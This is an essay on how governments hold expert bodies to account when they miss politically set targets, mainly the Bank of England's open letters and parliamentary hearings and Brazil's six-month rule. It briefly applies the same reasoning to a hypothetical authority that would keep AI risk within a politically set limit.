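# Explanation duties and government overrides when an expert body misses a politically set target, from central banks to AI

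## Who sets the target, who pursues it, and what can follow a miss

Many governments delegate part of their work to an expert body, an unelected institution with legal power to pursue a goal that others have set. Central banks are the most familiar example. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2% a year, and a committee of the Bank of England tries to meet it, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. Every such body eventually misses its target, and ministers may then want an explanation, a different decision or a different governor. The stronger of these demands can undo the independence that was the reason for delegating.

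A government that asked experts to keep the risk from advanced AI within a politically chosen limit would face the same difficulty. No government has done this yet, so the evidence has to come from fields that already have rules for missed targets. Most of the vocabulary is from central banking.

### Why governments delegate

The argument for delegation starts from timing, because a cut in interest rates raises spending and employment fairly soon but raises prices later. In *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that politicians who control the rate face pressure to overstimulate the economy before an election. Voters enjoy the extra jobs and output, but these gains soon disappear, and the inflation comes after the election.

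Britain ran its monetary policy this way until 1997, with the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) setting interest rates after taking advice from the Bank of England. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, recount that in the months before the May 1997 election the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, repeatedly rejected the Bank's advice to raise rates. Clarke may have had sound economic reasons, but an outside observer could not tell whether his reasons were economic or electoral, and such doubt is harmful even when the decision is sound.

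The cost runs through expectations. Economists often write a country's output as

y = y* + β(π − πᵉ) + ε

where y* is output at full employment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they settled wages and prices, β is a positive number, and ε is a shock to supply, such as a jump in energy costs. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation and workers accept pay rises to match. Once those wages are fixed, the government can push output above y* by letting inflation run to, say, 4%. Workers can foresee this, so they bargain for 4% from the start. Actual and expected inflation are then equal, the bracket is zero, and output is back at y*. The country has 2 points of extra inflation and nothing to show for it. Keeping the promise would have served everyone better, but nobody had a reason to believe it. The literature calls this problem dynamic inconsistency.

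Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, trace the idea of central bank independence to papers from 1977 and 1983, which first argued for a binding monetary rule that a mere technical institute could carry out. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff then proposed a more flexible remedy, which was to delegate policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does and is free to respond to events. In Rogoff's model, this banker does too little to protect output when a shock hits, so the theory behind independent central banks also implies that a bank can be too independent.

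The evidence mostly favours central bank independence, with some caveats. Debelle and Fischer reported that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. The relationship disappears when developing countries are included, and it may partly reflect a national aversion to inflation that produces both stable prices and an independent bank. Recessions also tended to do more economic damage where the bank was more independent. In the disinflation of the early 1980s, Germany, whose Bundesbank was highly credible, lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point of inflation it removed, compared with about 1.8% in the United States.

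The Treasury Committee (2026), in *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose*, put average British inflation at 2.5% since independence, compared with 7.3% between 1967 and 1997. This difference overstates the effect of delegation, because Britain had already adopted an inflation target in 1992 and high inflation receded across much of the world in the same period. The bond market's reaction to the announcement of the Bank's independence on 6 May 1997 is cleaner evidence. Yields on long-term government bonds fell sharply, which Bernanke thought probably reflected a fall in the inflation investors expected.

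### Choosing the goal and choosing the instrument

Debelle and Fischer distinguished goal independence from instrument independence, and most later writers have kept the distinction. A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose how to pursue those aims. In 1994 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because an agreement with the government specified its goal. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a stated rate would have neither. In a 2019 speech, a Boston Fed official called the goals and the means the "what" and the "how" of monetary policy.

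Setting the target and pursuing it are split because they raise different problems. Deciding how much unemployment a country should bear to bring inflation down means weighing some people's losses against others', and elected politicians have the better claim to do that. The pre-election temptation arises mainly over the instrument. Debelle and Fischer found some statistical support for the split among 17 industrialised countries. Low inflation was most closely associated with a legal mandate for monetary stability and with the bank's control of its own instruments. Rules about who appoints the governor and board showed no significant effect.

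The *Bank of England Act 1998* puts the distinction into law. Section 10 removes monetary policy from the Treasury's general power to give the Bank directions. Section 11 gives the Bank the objectives of maintaining price stability and, "subject to that", supporting the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and jobs. The Bank may therefore pursue growth only so far as price stability allows.

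Section 11 does not define price stability. Under section 12 the Treasury must specify in a notice, at least once every 12 months, what price stability consists of and what the government's economic policy is. It must publish the notice and lay a copy before Parliament. In practice the notice is a letter from the Chancellor to the Governor containing the remit, which states the target and the conditions attached to it.

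The government sets the UK's inflation target, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, re-confirmed a target of 2%, measured by the 12-month rise in consumer prices. Financial News (2026), in *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC*, reported that the Committee must treat the target as symmetric, so inflation below 2% counts as a miss just as inflation above it does. In November the nine-member Committee raised its main interest rate to 4%, as the Bank of England (2026) announced in *Bank rate increased to 4%*. The government is "told, not asked", as Allen (2022) wrote in *Models of Central Banking and the Organisation of the Bank of England*, and the Treasury representative who attends the Committee's meetings has no vote.

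Section 12 sets no upper or lower limit on the inflation target. A Chancellor who wanted looser policy could not lawfully use it to order a rate cut, but could define price stability as 4% inflation. The obstacle is publicity, because Parliament and the bond market would see the notice on the same day.

Other countries choose their targets differently. In Salib and Ghazaleh's comparison, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve set their own inflation targets, while in Australia and Canada the government and central bank set them together. The Governor of the Bank of England told a House of Lords committee in 1999 that the Monetary Policy Committee preferred the government to set the target.

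### What can follow a miss

Debelle and Fischer described two ways to hold a central bank accountable. It can have to justify its behaviour, or it can pay a penalty for bad outcomes. Governments have worked out several devices between a polite request for reasons and the sack. In rough order of severity they are:

1. Publish an explanation. An explanation duty obliges the body to state in public why it missed and what it will do next. In Britain it takes the form of an open letter from the Governor to the Chancellor, and the trigger is inflation more than 1 percentage point from target. The letter gives outsiders material for a judgement and commits the body to a plan they can check later.
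2. Face a hearing. Legislators question the officials in person. The writer of a letter decides which points to address, whereas a hearing lets somebody else choose the questions and press on a weak answer.
3. Have the target changed. The government rewrites the remit. This is meant to repair an instruction that no longer fits the economy or the public's wishes.
4. Take a direction. An override allows elected government to direct the body's decision or replace it with another. A reserve power, such as section 19 of the 1998 Act, is an override that the law keeps for exceptional circumstances. It exists to stop grave harm, and it moves responsibility for the decision onto ministers.
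5. Lose office. Dismissal is the plainest sanction, a consequence that falls on the body or its head after a failure. It removes someone who has done the job badly, and the prospect of it should make the successor more careful.

Explanations and hearings leave every decision with the experts. A direction temporarily takes control of the instrument away from them, which brings back the temptation that delegation was supposed to remove. Dismissal leaves the experts in control of the instrument but can have a similar effect if the next governor concludes that keeping the job means pleasing the minister. A change of target fits the ranking least well, because the body may welcome a looser target that turns a miss into a success.

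Not every country combines a politically set target with a duty to explain misses and a government override. Salib and Ghazaleh list no executive override for the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan or the Federal Reserve.

A power to overrule can also affect behaviour without being used. Debelle and Fischer summarise a 1992 model by Susanne Lohmann in which the government may overrule an inflation-averse central banker, but only by incurring a penalty. In equilibrium it never does, because the banker anticipates when it would and responds more strongly to large shocks, which leaves society better off. The penalty must be large enough to stop ministers from overruling the banker before every election, but small enough that the threat remains credible. An override with no recorded use may therefore be effective or irrelevant, and the number of uses alone does not show which.

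### Luck, judgement, or the wrong target

The size of a miss says little about what should follow, because three quite different things can produce it.

One is bad luck, the ε in the equation above. In April 2026 the Governor wrote to the Chancellor because inflation had reached 3.3% in March. HM Treasury's reply, *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's projection that inflation would dip and then return to 3.3% in the third quarter, because the Iran war had raised energy costs. British interest rates could not have lowered the price of oil. The Bank told the Treasury Committee that trying to offset such a shock at once could cause "undesirable volatility in output" while doing little about the source of the higher prices, as Financial News (2026) reported in *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*. Healey's remit therefore lets the Monetary Policy Committee tolerate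 a temporary deviation from the target. New Zealand's agreement of the early 1990s similarly allowed for supply shocks.

When a miss is due to bad luck, the fitting response is to ask for an explanation and then be patient, while watching whether the temporary inflation is becoming permanent. If a governor were dismissed over an oil shock, the next one would learn to hold inflation down however many jobs were lost. A serious theoretical objection comes from a 1993 model by Carl Walsh, in which the best contract fines the central banker in proportion to inflation, whatever its cause. The fine cancels the bias towards inflation without suppressing the response to shocks, because the banker in the model also cares about output as much as society does. Debelle and Fischer note that if the government does not know the banker's preferences, the same fine may produce less inflation than society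 wants. Governments rarely know the preferences of the people they appoint, which seems a good reason to ask about causes before imposing a penalty.

A different response is needed when the body judged badly, meaning that it could have done better with the information it had. The British inflation of the early 2020s probably reflects both bad luck and bad judgement. The Committee had raised Bank Rate only twice by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and took it to 5.25% by August 2023. The invasion was bad luck. Whether the Committee should have raised rates earlier and faster is a question of judgement, and it helps to compare the Bank with others who had the same information. Bernanke, who later reviewed the Bank's forecasting, noted that its record was similar to that of other central banks and of private British forecasters. This is evidence against carelessness peculiar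 to the Bank, but the Bank may still have judged badly, since forecasters who share assumptions can make the same mistake.

When an expert body misses its target through poor judgement, the useful responses change how it thinks, through hard questioning, better methods and, if the errors persist, different people. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, the Bank committed to acting on all of them, and in January 2026 it published its first Forecast Evaluation Report. Ministers have no special skill at setting interest rates, so an override makes sense only when the error is doing serious damage and the experts will not correct it.

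The fault can also lie in the target. Reaching it may require sacrifices the public would refuse to make, or the public may now care more about something the target leaves out. Replacing the governor would then leave the successor with the same flawed target. Fixing it is up to whoever set it, and politicians disagree about goals. New Zealand gave maximum employment equal weight with price stability in 2019, then returned to price stability alone after a change of government in 2023.

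If a government loosens the target just after a miss, people who set wages and prices may expect it to do the same next time, which makes the target less credible. This risk is lower when the government changes the target at a scheduled review, for reasons that would hold even if the body had hit it. Britain reviews its remit every year, which gives the government more chances to correct a bad target but also more chances to loosen a good one. The Bank told MPs that many other countries review their remits perhaps every five years.

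Someone has to work out which of these causes led to the miss. The body that missed its target knows most about its own reasoning, but it also gains most from describing a mistake as bad luck. An explanation normally comes before any harsher response because it supplies the evidence needed to choose what to do next. A hearing then lets outsiders test that evidence.

### An authority for AI risk

An AI risk authority would be an expert body required to keep the risk from advanced AI within a politically chosen limit. None exists, either nationally or under a treaty. Some existing bodies deal with AI as part of a narrower task. In its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), for example, HM Treasury thanks that Bank of England committee for its work on AI, including on market stability. But the committee's primary objective is financial stability, and AI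 is one of several risks to it. For an AI risk authority, the target would be the limit on AI risk. By analogy with the 1998 Act, elected politicians would set that limit and the authority would choose the instruments, which might include licences or conditions on training new systems. Under a treaty, the member states (the treaty parties) would take the government's place.

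## Open letters in the United Kingdom and Brazil

The Bank of England's duty to write an open letter when inflation misses its target dates from 1997. The duty is in the remit the Chancellor gives the Bank, not in the Bank of England Act, so a Chancellor could drop it at the next annual review. In Brazil, a presidential decree imposes a similar duty. Brazil's central bank can miss its target for longer before it has to write a letter, but the letter must say when inflation will be back within the target limits.

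### How the British procedure works

The procedure starts with the monthly consumer price inflation figure from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, set out the steps in the November 2024 *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves 2024), and John Healey kept them in October 2026.

1. The ONS publishes a figure more than 1 percentage point from the 2% target, which means above 3% or below 1%. A figure of exactly 3.0% does not count.
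2. The Monetary Policy Committee holds its next meeting and sets Bank Rate, its main interest rate. The Governor's letter comes out with the minutes. If the figure appears after the meeting has begun but before the minutes are out, the Governor has seven days from the release of the figure.
3. The Chancellor replies in public, normally on the same day.
4. If inflation is still more than 1 point from target after three months, the Governor writes again.

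According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the Governor's letter should set out:

- the outlook for inflation and the reasons it has moved away from target
- what the Committee is doing about it
- the horizon over which the Committee thinks it right to bring inflation back
- the trade-off it has made between stable inflation and stable output in deciding how large and how long the miss should be
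- how all this meets the government's objectives for monetary policy

The first letter, in April 2007, came out on the same day as the inflation figure that triggered it, before the Committee had met to discuss it. A Governor writing that early can explain what happened but can hardly announce a plan. The March 2020 remit already had the present timing, in which the letter waits for a Committee meeting. The Treasury's stated reason is that the Committee needs time to form a strategy and weigh the trade-offs. The length of the wait depends on the meeting calendar. It was eight days in April 2026, but the letter about a figure the ONS published on 24 March 2021 did not appear until 6 May.

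Reeves added that the thresholds "do not define a target range". A Committee that let inflation settle at 2.9% would not have to write a letter, but it would still be missing its target.

### What the trade-off means

Of the five items, the trade-off is the hardest to write about, and it matters most for the division of labour between ministers and experts. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, a Bank of England staff analysis, describe the Committee as trying to keep a loss as small as possible. For a single period the loss is

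L = (π − π\*)² + λ(y − y\*)²

where π − π\* is the gap between inflation and its target, y − y\* is the gap between output and its full-employment level, and λ is the weight the Committee puts on output. Large gaps count disproportionately because both terms are squared. The remit implies that λ is above zero, since it allows temporary misses for the sake of stable output, but gives no value for it. Harrison and Waldron therefore call the remit an incomplete contract between the government and the Committee.

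In an invented example, a supply shock would push inflation 2 points above target, and each 1% of output the Committee gives up lowers inflation by half a point. A Committee with λ = 0 cares only about inflation, so it accepts a 4% loss of output and hits the target exactly. With λ = 0.25, the best choice is to lose 2% of output and leave inflation 1 point above target. With λ = 0.75, the best choice is to lose 1% of output and leave inflation 1.5 points above target. Only this last Committee has to write a letter, although it may be doing exactly what the government wants.

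So a letter is not an admission of failure. Harrison and Waldron see the exchange as a way to open the Committee's implied choice of λ to public scrutiny. Under this view, the Governor explains the trade-off and the Chancellor gives an opinion on whether the balance is right. This would complete the contract neatly if both did their part.

### The exchange of April 2026

On 30 April 2026 the Governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Reeves about inflation of 3.3% in March (Bailey (2026)).

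Most of the letter explains the miss and the outlook, and does so well. Bailey attributed the rise in inflation since February mainly to the conflict in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 pence in April, and diesel from 141 to 190. But by his figures, energy prices directly contributed only 0.3 points to March's inflation, which was 1.3 points above target, so most of that overshoot had other causes. He also reported that services prices were rising at 4.5% a year.

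The war had a larger effect on the inflation forecast. Bank staff projected inflation of 3.3% for the third quarter, 1.4 points higher than they had projected in February, so before the war they had expected about 1.9%. These figures roughly separate an old overshoot that the Bank had expected to fade from a new one that it could not have prevented.

Bailey reported that the Committee had kept Bank Rate at 3.75% and "stands ready to act as necessary". He described three scenarios for energy prices, in which larger and longer-lasting rises feed more strongly into wages and other prices, but he did not say how the Committee would set interest rates in any of them.

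He gave no date for the horizon, saying only that inflation would return to 2% "sustainably in the medium term". He listed what the Committee considers when it chooses a horizon, including how persistent a shock is and how quickly interest rates affect the economy, but he did not say which horizon it had chosen.

Bailey did not say how much output the Committee was prepared to lose, or how much extra inflation it was accepting to limit that loss. He came closest to discussing this trade-off when he wrote that weak activity and a weak labour market would probably limit the knock-on effects of higher energy prices.

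He restated the government's objectives and wrote that the Committee pursues the target "in a way that helps to sustain growth and employment", an assurance that readers cannot check.

In fairness to Bailey, the remit lets the Governor refer to the Bank's much longer Monetary Policy Report, and some of the missing analysis may belong there. But the Chancellor asked for these five things in the letter, where people who don't read the report can find them.

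Reeves replied the same day. The remit she had issued in 2024 described the reply as "confirming whether an appropriate balance has been struck" in the Committee's judgements. Her reply, which HM Treasury published, does not confirm this. She affirmed the Bank's independence and wrote that responsibility for returning inflation to 2% "rests with the MPC". Most of the rest covers the government's own measures. The government had frozen rail fares and prescription charges and taken £150 off energy bills, measures that forecasters expected to lower inflation by 0.4 points that year. It had since allocated over £50 million for low-income households and businesses that heat with oil, and raised a levy on electricity generators from 45% to 55%.

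The 0.4 points show that ministers can move the figure by which the public judges the Bank. Otherwise the reply adds little beyond a public record that the Chancellor did not object. She may have had good reason to say so little. If she had written that the Committee was giving too little weight to jobs, she would in effect have been asking for lower interest rates, and bond investors would have read the letter that way. Still, the exchange ended without the Governor stating the trade-off or the Chancellor judging it.

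### From ten quiet years to a run of letters

The designers of the procedure might have expected frequent letters from the start. In 1998 Charles Bean, an academic economist who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be more than 1 point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. But nobody had to write for ten years, according to Bank evidence to MPs reported by Financial News in December 2026. Mervyn King, then Governor, sent the first letter, to Gordon Brown, in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1% in March.

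Luck probably explains much of the quiet decade. Harrison and Waldron found that shocks that push inflation and output in opposite directions were relatively rare between 1993 and 2007 and have been much more frequent since. Bean's estimate was badly wrong for the first ten years but looks more reasonable for the period since 2021.

Some of the letters have been about inflation that was too low. Inflation was 0.2% in August 2020, and Bailey also had to explain a figure of 0.4% for February 2021 (Bank of England, 2021). By September 2021 he was writing about inflation that was too high, after it rose from 2.0% in July to 3.2% in August (HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor*, 2021). Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The letters of December 2022 and March 2023 addressed figures of 10.7% and 10.4%. The figure was 8.7% in the next exchange, published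 in June 2023 (HM Treasury, 2023), and 6.7% in that September's exchange.

Inflation then stayed close to 2% for much of 2024, and the letters stopped until June 2025. Inflation of 3.5% in April triggered that month's exchange, but the ONS had overstated the figure by 0.1 points because of an error in its vehicle tax data. HM Treasury noted that the correct figure would also have required a letter. If the published figure had been 3.1%, the same error would have triggered a letter that the correct figure of 3.0% did not require.

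Further exchanges followed in September and December 2025 and in April 2026. In the latest, on 17 September 2026, Bailey wrote about August inflation of 3.1%, a tenth of a point over the trigger, and Healey replied the same day. Inflation has since risen, and on 21 October Pylas (2026), in *UK Treasury chief vows to give families 'some breathing space'*, reported that it was at its highest in a year. Under the three-month rule, another letter is likely around the end of 2026 unless inflation falls quickly.

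### Brazil's six-month rule

Brazil adopted inflation targeting in 1999. The National Monetary Council sets the target, and its members are the finance minister, the planning minister and the president of the central bank. The target is 3%, with a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points on each side, so the central bank has to account for a miss only if inflation falls below 1.5% or rises above 4.5%.

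Until the end of 2024, only the calendar-year figure counted in Brazil, so inflation could be outside the target range from January to November without consequence if it was back inside by December. The central bank missed the target eight times under this rule and wrote a letter each time, the last in January 2025, after inflation of 4.83% in 2024.

Decree 12,079 of June 2024 replaced the annual test with a continuous one from January 2025. The bank misses its target when 12-month inflation has been outside the interval for six consecutive months. It must then publish an open letter to the finance minister and a note in its monetary policy report. These must explain in detail the causes, the measures needed to bring inflation back inside the interval, and how long the bank expects those measures to take. If inflation has not returned within that time, or if the bank wants to change its measures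 or deadline, it must write again.

The new rule led to a letter at the first opportunity. Inflation stayed above 4.5% every month from January 2025, when it was 4.56%, to June, when it was 5.35%. On 10 July Gabriel Galípolo, the central bank's president, wrote to the finance minister, Fernando Haddad. He blamed factors including a strong economy, the exchange rate, electricity costs and the weather, and expected inflation to return to the interval by the end of the first quarter of 2026. It did so in November 2025, about four months early, when it fell to 4.46%.

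Anyone with access to the monthly figures could check that forecast, unlike Bailey's "medium term". But the Brazilian bank chooses its own deadline, so it has an incentive to leave itself some slack. The deadline also applies only to the edge of the interval, and inflation of 4.46% is still well above the 3% target. Even so, a generous deadline gives the finance minister something definite to object to.

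### The two triggers on one inflation path

The table applies both triggers to the same invented inflation path. It measures inflation in percentage points above target because the two countries' targets differ, and it ignores the delay before figures and letters appear.

| Month | Points above target | British trigger (more than 1 point) | Brazilian trigger (more than 1.5 points for six months) |
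|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | | |
| 2 | 1.2 | Letter | |
| 3 | 1.7 | | 1 month outside |
| 4 | 1.9 | | 2 months |
| 5 | 2.1 | Letter | 3 months |
| 6 | 1.4 | | Back inside, count restarts |
| 7 | 1.8 | | 1 month outside |
| 8 | 2.0 | Letter | 2 months |
| 9 | 1.9 | | 3 months |
| 10 | 1.8 | | 4 months |
| 11 | 1.7 | Letter | 5 months |
| 12 | 1.6 | | 6 months: letter |
| 13 | 1.2 | | |
| 14 | 0.8 | No letter due | |

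A British Governor would write four letters before a Brazilian one wrote any. By month 12, inflation would have averaged 1.6 points above target for a year and would be past its peak.

Nearly all of this delay comes from the requirement of six consecutive months, and in particular from the restart of the count. The wider interval accounts for little of it, since a trigger of 1.5 points with no waiting period would have produced a letter in month 3, one month after the British one. Inflation dips to 1.4 points above target in month 6, a change too small for households to notice, and the restart delays the letter from month 8 to month 12.

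Bailey wrote three letters in 2025, but he would have written none under Brazil's rule. British inflation was 3.4% in May, between 3.6% and 3.8% from June to October, and 3.2% in November. With Brazil's interval around the British target, the upper limit would have been 3.5%. Inflation was above that for five months in a row, which is too short a run to require a letter in Brazil.

The Brazilian rule makes sense if the main concern is to avoid demanding explanations for temporary shocks. The British rule is better at bringing out a plan while there is still time to question it, and a false alarm requires only a few pages of writing, so for letters the early trigger seems the better choice. A government could combine it with Brazil's deadline.

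### Whether letters change anything

There seems to be no published study that isolates the effect of open letters on markets or policy. Such a study would be very difficult in Britain because the rate decision, the minutes and the letter now come out together, so a researcher cannot tell which of them moved bond prices. Researchers might compare months when inflation was 3.0% with months when it was 3.1%, since the economy would be much the same and only the higher figure requires a letter. However, Britain has had few such months.

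Publishing the letter also cannot influence the decision it describes, because the Committee has already made that decision. A letter could affect policy only beforehand, if members wanted to avoid writing one or found their planned decision hard to defend, or afterwards, if the Chancellor's reply or the public reaction changed their minds.

Recent decisions show no clear sign of either. The Committee held Bank Rate at 4% at the time of the September 2025 letter. In December, with inflation still 1.2 points above target, Bailey (2025) reported a cut to 3.75%. The Committee then held the rate at the meetings that came with the letters of April and September 2026. It raised the rate to 4% in November 2026, but inflation had risen in the meantime, which is enough to explain the increase. It seems that the Committee follows its forecasts and would have done the same without the letters. Having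 to write may still make members settle on a shared account of what went wrong, but such an effect would not show up in the interest rate.

Letters sent every three months can become routine, and those of 2025 and 2026 partly did. In September, Bailey (2025) explained the Committee's approach in a passage of well over 100 words about its legal objectives, the primacy of price stability and the factors that determine the horizon. He used almost the same words in his letters of December 2025 and April 2026. Over that time, the main causes of the overshoot changed from food prices and administered prices, such as water bills, to a war, and the Committee held the rate, cut it and then held it again.

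The format has also become looser. In 2021 Bailey opened with a checklist that included the horizon and the trade-off, and he still used a similar one in December 2022 and March 2023. The checklist made it easier to notice when an item had not been addressed. His letters of 2025 and 2026 have three headings, for the causes, the outlook and the policy action, and refer to the remaining items only as "other considerations".

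A Governor has some reason to repeat the same account of the Committee's objectives in each letter. Investors study central bank statements for small changes of wording, so rephrasing the Committee's approach every quarter might send signals by accident. But this does not justify leaving out the horizon or the trade-off, which should differ from one shock to the next.

A series of letters is most useful for tracking forecasts. In September 2025 Bailey expected inflation to move towards 2% during 2026. In December he expected it to be close to 2% from April. When he wrote at the end of April, it was 3.3% and he expected it to be higher later in the year. He recalled his earlier forecast and named the event that had upset it. A reader with no training in economics can compare the three letters and see what the Bank expected, when that changed and what reason it gave.

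In its December 2026 evidence to the Treasury Committee, the Bank described the open-letter procedure as relatively uncommon internationally. It also argued that the essential principles of the British framework should stay, but that the machinery could change if that served the public. The rarity of open letters is weak evidence against them, because some central banks, such as the Federal Reserve, set their own targets and so have no target-setting minister who might want an explanation for a miss.

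## Parliamentary hearings on the Bank of England

The Governor's open letter of April 2026 did not state the Monetary Policy Committee's horizon for returning inflation to target or its trade-off between inflation and output. MPs can ask about such gaps in person. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which has 11 MPs, regularly questions the Governor and the other rate-setters and publishes a verdict on each person chosen to join them. It cannot block an appointment, change an interest rate or impose a penalty.

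### What the Treasury Committee can do

The Treasury Committee covers the Treasury, the tax authority and their associated public bodies, according to its *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). Its powers come from the Commons' Standing Order 152, which lets it send for people, papers and records.

The Treasury Committee holds hearings on monetary policy after the Bank's quarterly Monetary Policy Reports. At a typical hearing on 24 February 2026, transcribed in *Bank of England Monetary Policy Reports* (2026), nine MPs put 50 numbered questions to four witnesses: the Governor, Andrew Bailey; the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill; and two of the four external members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), Megan Greene and Alan Taylor. The Governor does not attend every hearing. At the previous one, in December 2025, the MPs questioned two deputy governors and two external members about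 a decision that had split the MPC almost evenly. MPC members also send the MPs written annual reports.

The committee also holds a hearing on each new rate-setter. The candidate submits a CV and a written questionnaire, and the MPs assess the candidate's personal independence and professional competence. The appointment has usually been announced by then. For example, the Bank announced Clare Lombardelli as deputy governor on 29 February 2024, and the Treasury Committee held her hearing on 16 April. Ministers may go ahead with an appointment whatever the MPs conclude.

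The committee has no formal sanction, but an unfavourable report can still end the career of someone whose job depends on trust. Charlotte Hogg became a deputy governor in February 2017, and on 2 March the committee found her competent. It then emerged that for four years she had not told the Bank that her brother worked at Barclays. She had assured the MPs that she complied with the Bank's code of conduct, which she had helped to write. On 14 March the committee withdrew its verdict, and Hogg resigned 25 minutes later, according to The Week's *Charlotte Hogg resigns from Bank of England after scathing MPs' report*. City A.M.'s *Charlotte Hogg's resignation as Bank of England's deputy governor was "disproportionate"* reported that the Bank's directors thought her resignation "entirely disproportionate to the original offence". The case concerned a conflict of interest, so it is weak evidence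 of whether MPs could force out a Governor who had missed the inflation target.

### What a hearing adds to a letter

At a hearing, members of the Monetary Policy Committee who voted differently explain their votes separately, and MPs can ask why they disagree. An open letter gives a single account on behalf of all nine members.

Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns inflation risks are "on the upside"* describes a 2026 hearing held after Greene had voted to raise rates and Taylor and Sir Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, had voted to hold them. Greene argued that acting early against rising wages and prices, and reversing later if necessary, would do less harm than waiting for proof and then acting more sharply. Ramsden replied that wage growth had repeatedly been lower than the Bank forecast. Taylor said that holding rates when markets had been expecting cuts was itself a decision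 to keep policy tight.

The MPs then asked whether the three disagreed about the economy or merely tolerated risk differently. Greene answered that they largely shared a framework but had different starting points, because she had already been worried about households' inflation expectations before the war in the Middle East. Her answer is close to the explanation missing from Bailey's letter. She still gave no figure for how much output the members would sacrifice, but readers can learn from her answer which evidence would change each member's mind.

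Hearings also put statements on a public record that others can check later, as happened with Hogg's testimony. The transcript shows when a Governor refuses to answer an MP's question, whereas a subject left out of a Governor's letter can go unnoticed.

MPs have limited time to question witnesses. Fifty questions among four witnesses is about 12 each, shared among nine MPs. At the hearing with Greene, Ramsden and Taylor, the MPs also asked about the Bank's losses on its bond holdings, a proposed tax on banks and the accounting effects of an Act of 1844. These are legitimate subjects, but they leave less time for the inflation forecast. The same MPs must also cover tax collection and the public finances, and their 2026 inquiry into the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, took four evidence sessions.

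Appointment hearings can be quicker still. On 22 October 2025 seven MPs on the Treasury Committee asked Stephen Blyth, a new member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, 37 questions. Their report, *Appointment of Professor Stephen Blyth to the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), came out at one minute past midnight. MPs can catch an obviously unsuitable candidate in that time, but they can hardly investigate anything the candidate said.

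MPs also have less expertise than the officials they question. The rate-setters can draw on the Bank's staff and models, and an MP with a handful of questions cannot easily show that a forecast rested on a bad assumption. Witnesses to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 disagreed about how well MPs cope. Ed Balls, a former Labour shadow chancellor, thought parliamentary scrutiny had become markedly more effective over 30 years. Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* saw no detailed and credible analysis of the Bank's decisions from Parliament. Both may be right, since MPs can become better at questioning officials without being able to check their calculations.

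### The Lords inquiry of 2023

That inquiry took place while public confidence in the Bank was falling sharply. Before the pandemic, a regular survey by the Bank and the pollster Ipsos found that the share of people satisfied with the Bank's control of inflation exceeded the share dissatisfied by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023, the dissatisfied share was larger by 21 points. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee published the inquiry's findings in *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023).

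The peers wanted to keep the Bank independent. They attributed the inflation after 2021 partly to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but thought errors in monetary policy had helped prolong it. In their view, the Bank had relied too heavily on inadequate forecasting models, and nobody had challenged the models enough. Such models generally assume that inflation will return to target, so a forecast of 2% two years ahead partly restates that assumption. Some witnesses also thought the Bank had paid too little attention to rapid growth in the money supply.

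Bailey told the peers that the Monetary Policy Committee does not simply adopt its models' forecasts. The models alone would have shown inflation falling well below target, he said, and the Committee had adjusted for that. This answers the criticism that the Committee forecasts mechanically, but it makes the members' judgement more important, and the peers doubted that the members thought differently enough from one another. Lord Bridges, who chaired the inquiry, later pointed out that the members had unanimously regarded the rise in inflation as temporary from March 2020 to September 2021. The peers accepted that other central banks had made the same mistake.

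The inquiry's best-known finding was that a "democratic deficit" had emerged. Ministers cannot challenge the Bank's decisions without compromising its independence, so the job falls to Parliament. But parliamentary scrutiny had not kept pace with the Bank's growing responsibilities or its balance sheet, which rose from about 5% of GDP in 2009 to about 50% by late 2021. In support, Lord Bridges cited a House of Lords Library count in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024). In five years, the Lords had held one debate and one urgent question specifically on the Bank's performance, and the Commons had held neither. The count excludes committee hearings, where most of the scrutiny happens, so it is a better measure of interest across Parliament than of the specialis committees' work.

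The peers' main recommendations were:

- The Treasury should shorten the list of matters that the Bank must take into account besides its main objectives. The chair of the Bank's board had counted 31 of them.
- The Chancellor should publish each year's remit in draft and lay the final version before both Houses, with an oral statement in each. A former deputy governor had told the peers that important changes to it had passed with hardly any public discussion.
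- Every five years Parliament should review the Bank's remit, operations and performance, with help from expert staff. The review would leave individual rate decisions alone.
- An independent review should examine how the Treasury chooses rate-setters, since three of the four deputy governors had worked there.

The five-yearly review is the most useful of these, because it would address the shortage of time and expertise without pressuring anyone over next month's interest rate. The Bank has an Independent Evaluation Office, but the office is part of the Bank and draws its staff from there. Carolina Garriga, a political scientist, said in the University of Essex's *Reassessing the independence of the Bank of England* (2023) that many legislatures ask central bankers to explain particular decisions, but that a public review of long-run performance is "quite exceptional". One peer, whose view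 Parallel Parliament records, objected on constitutional grounds that managing the relationship with the Bank is the government's job, and that Parliament should judge how well ministers do it.

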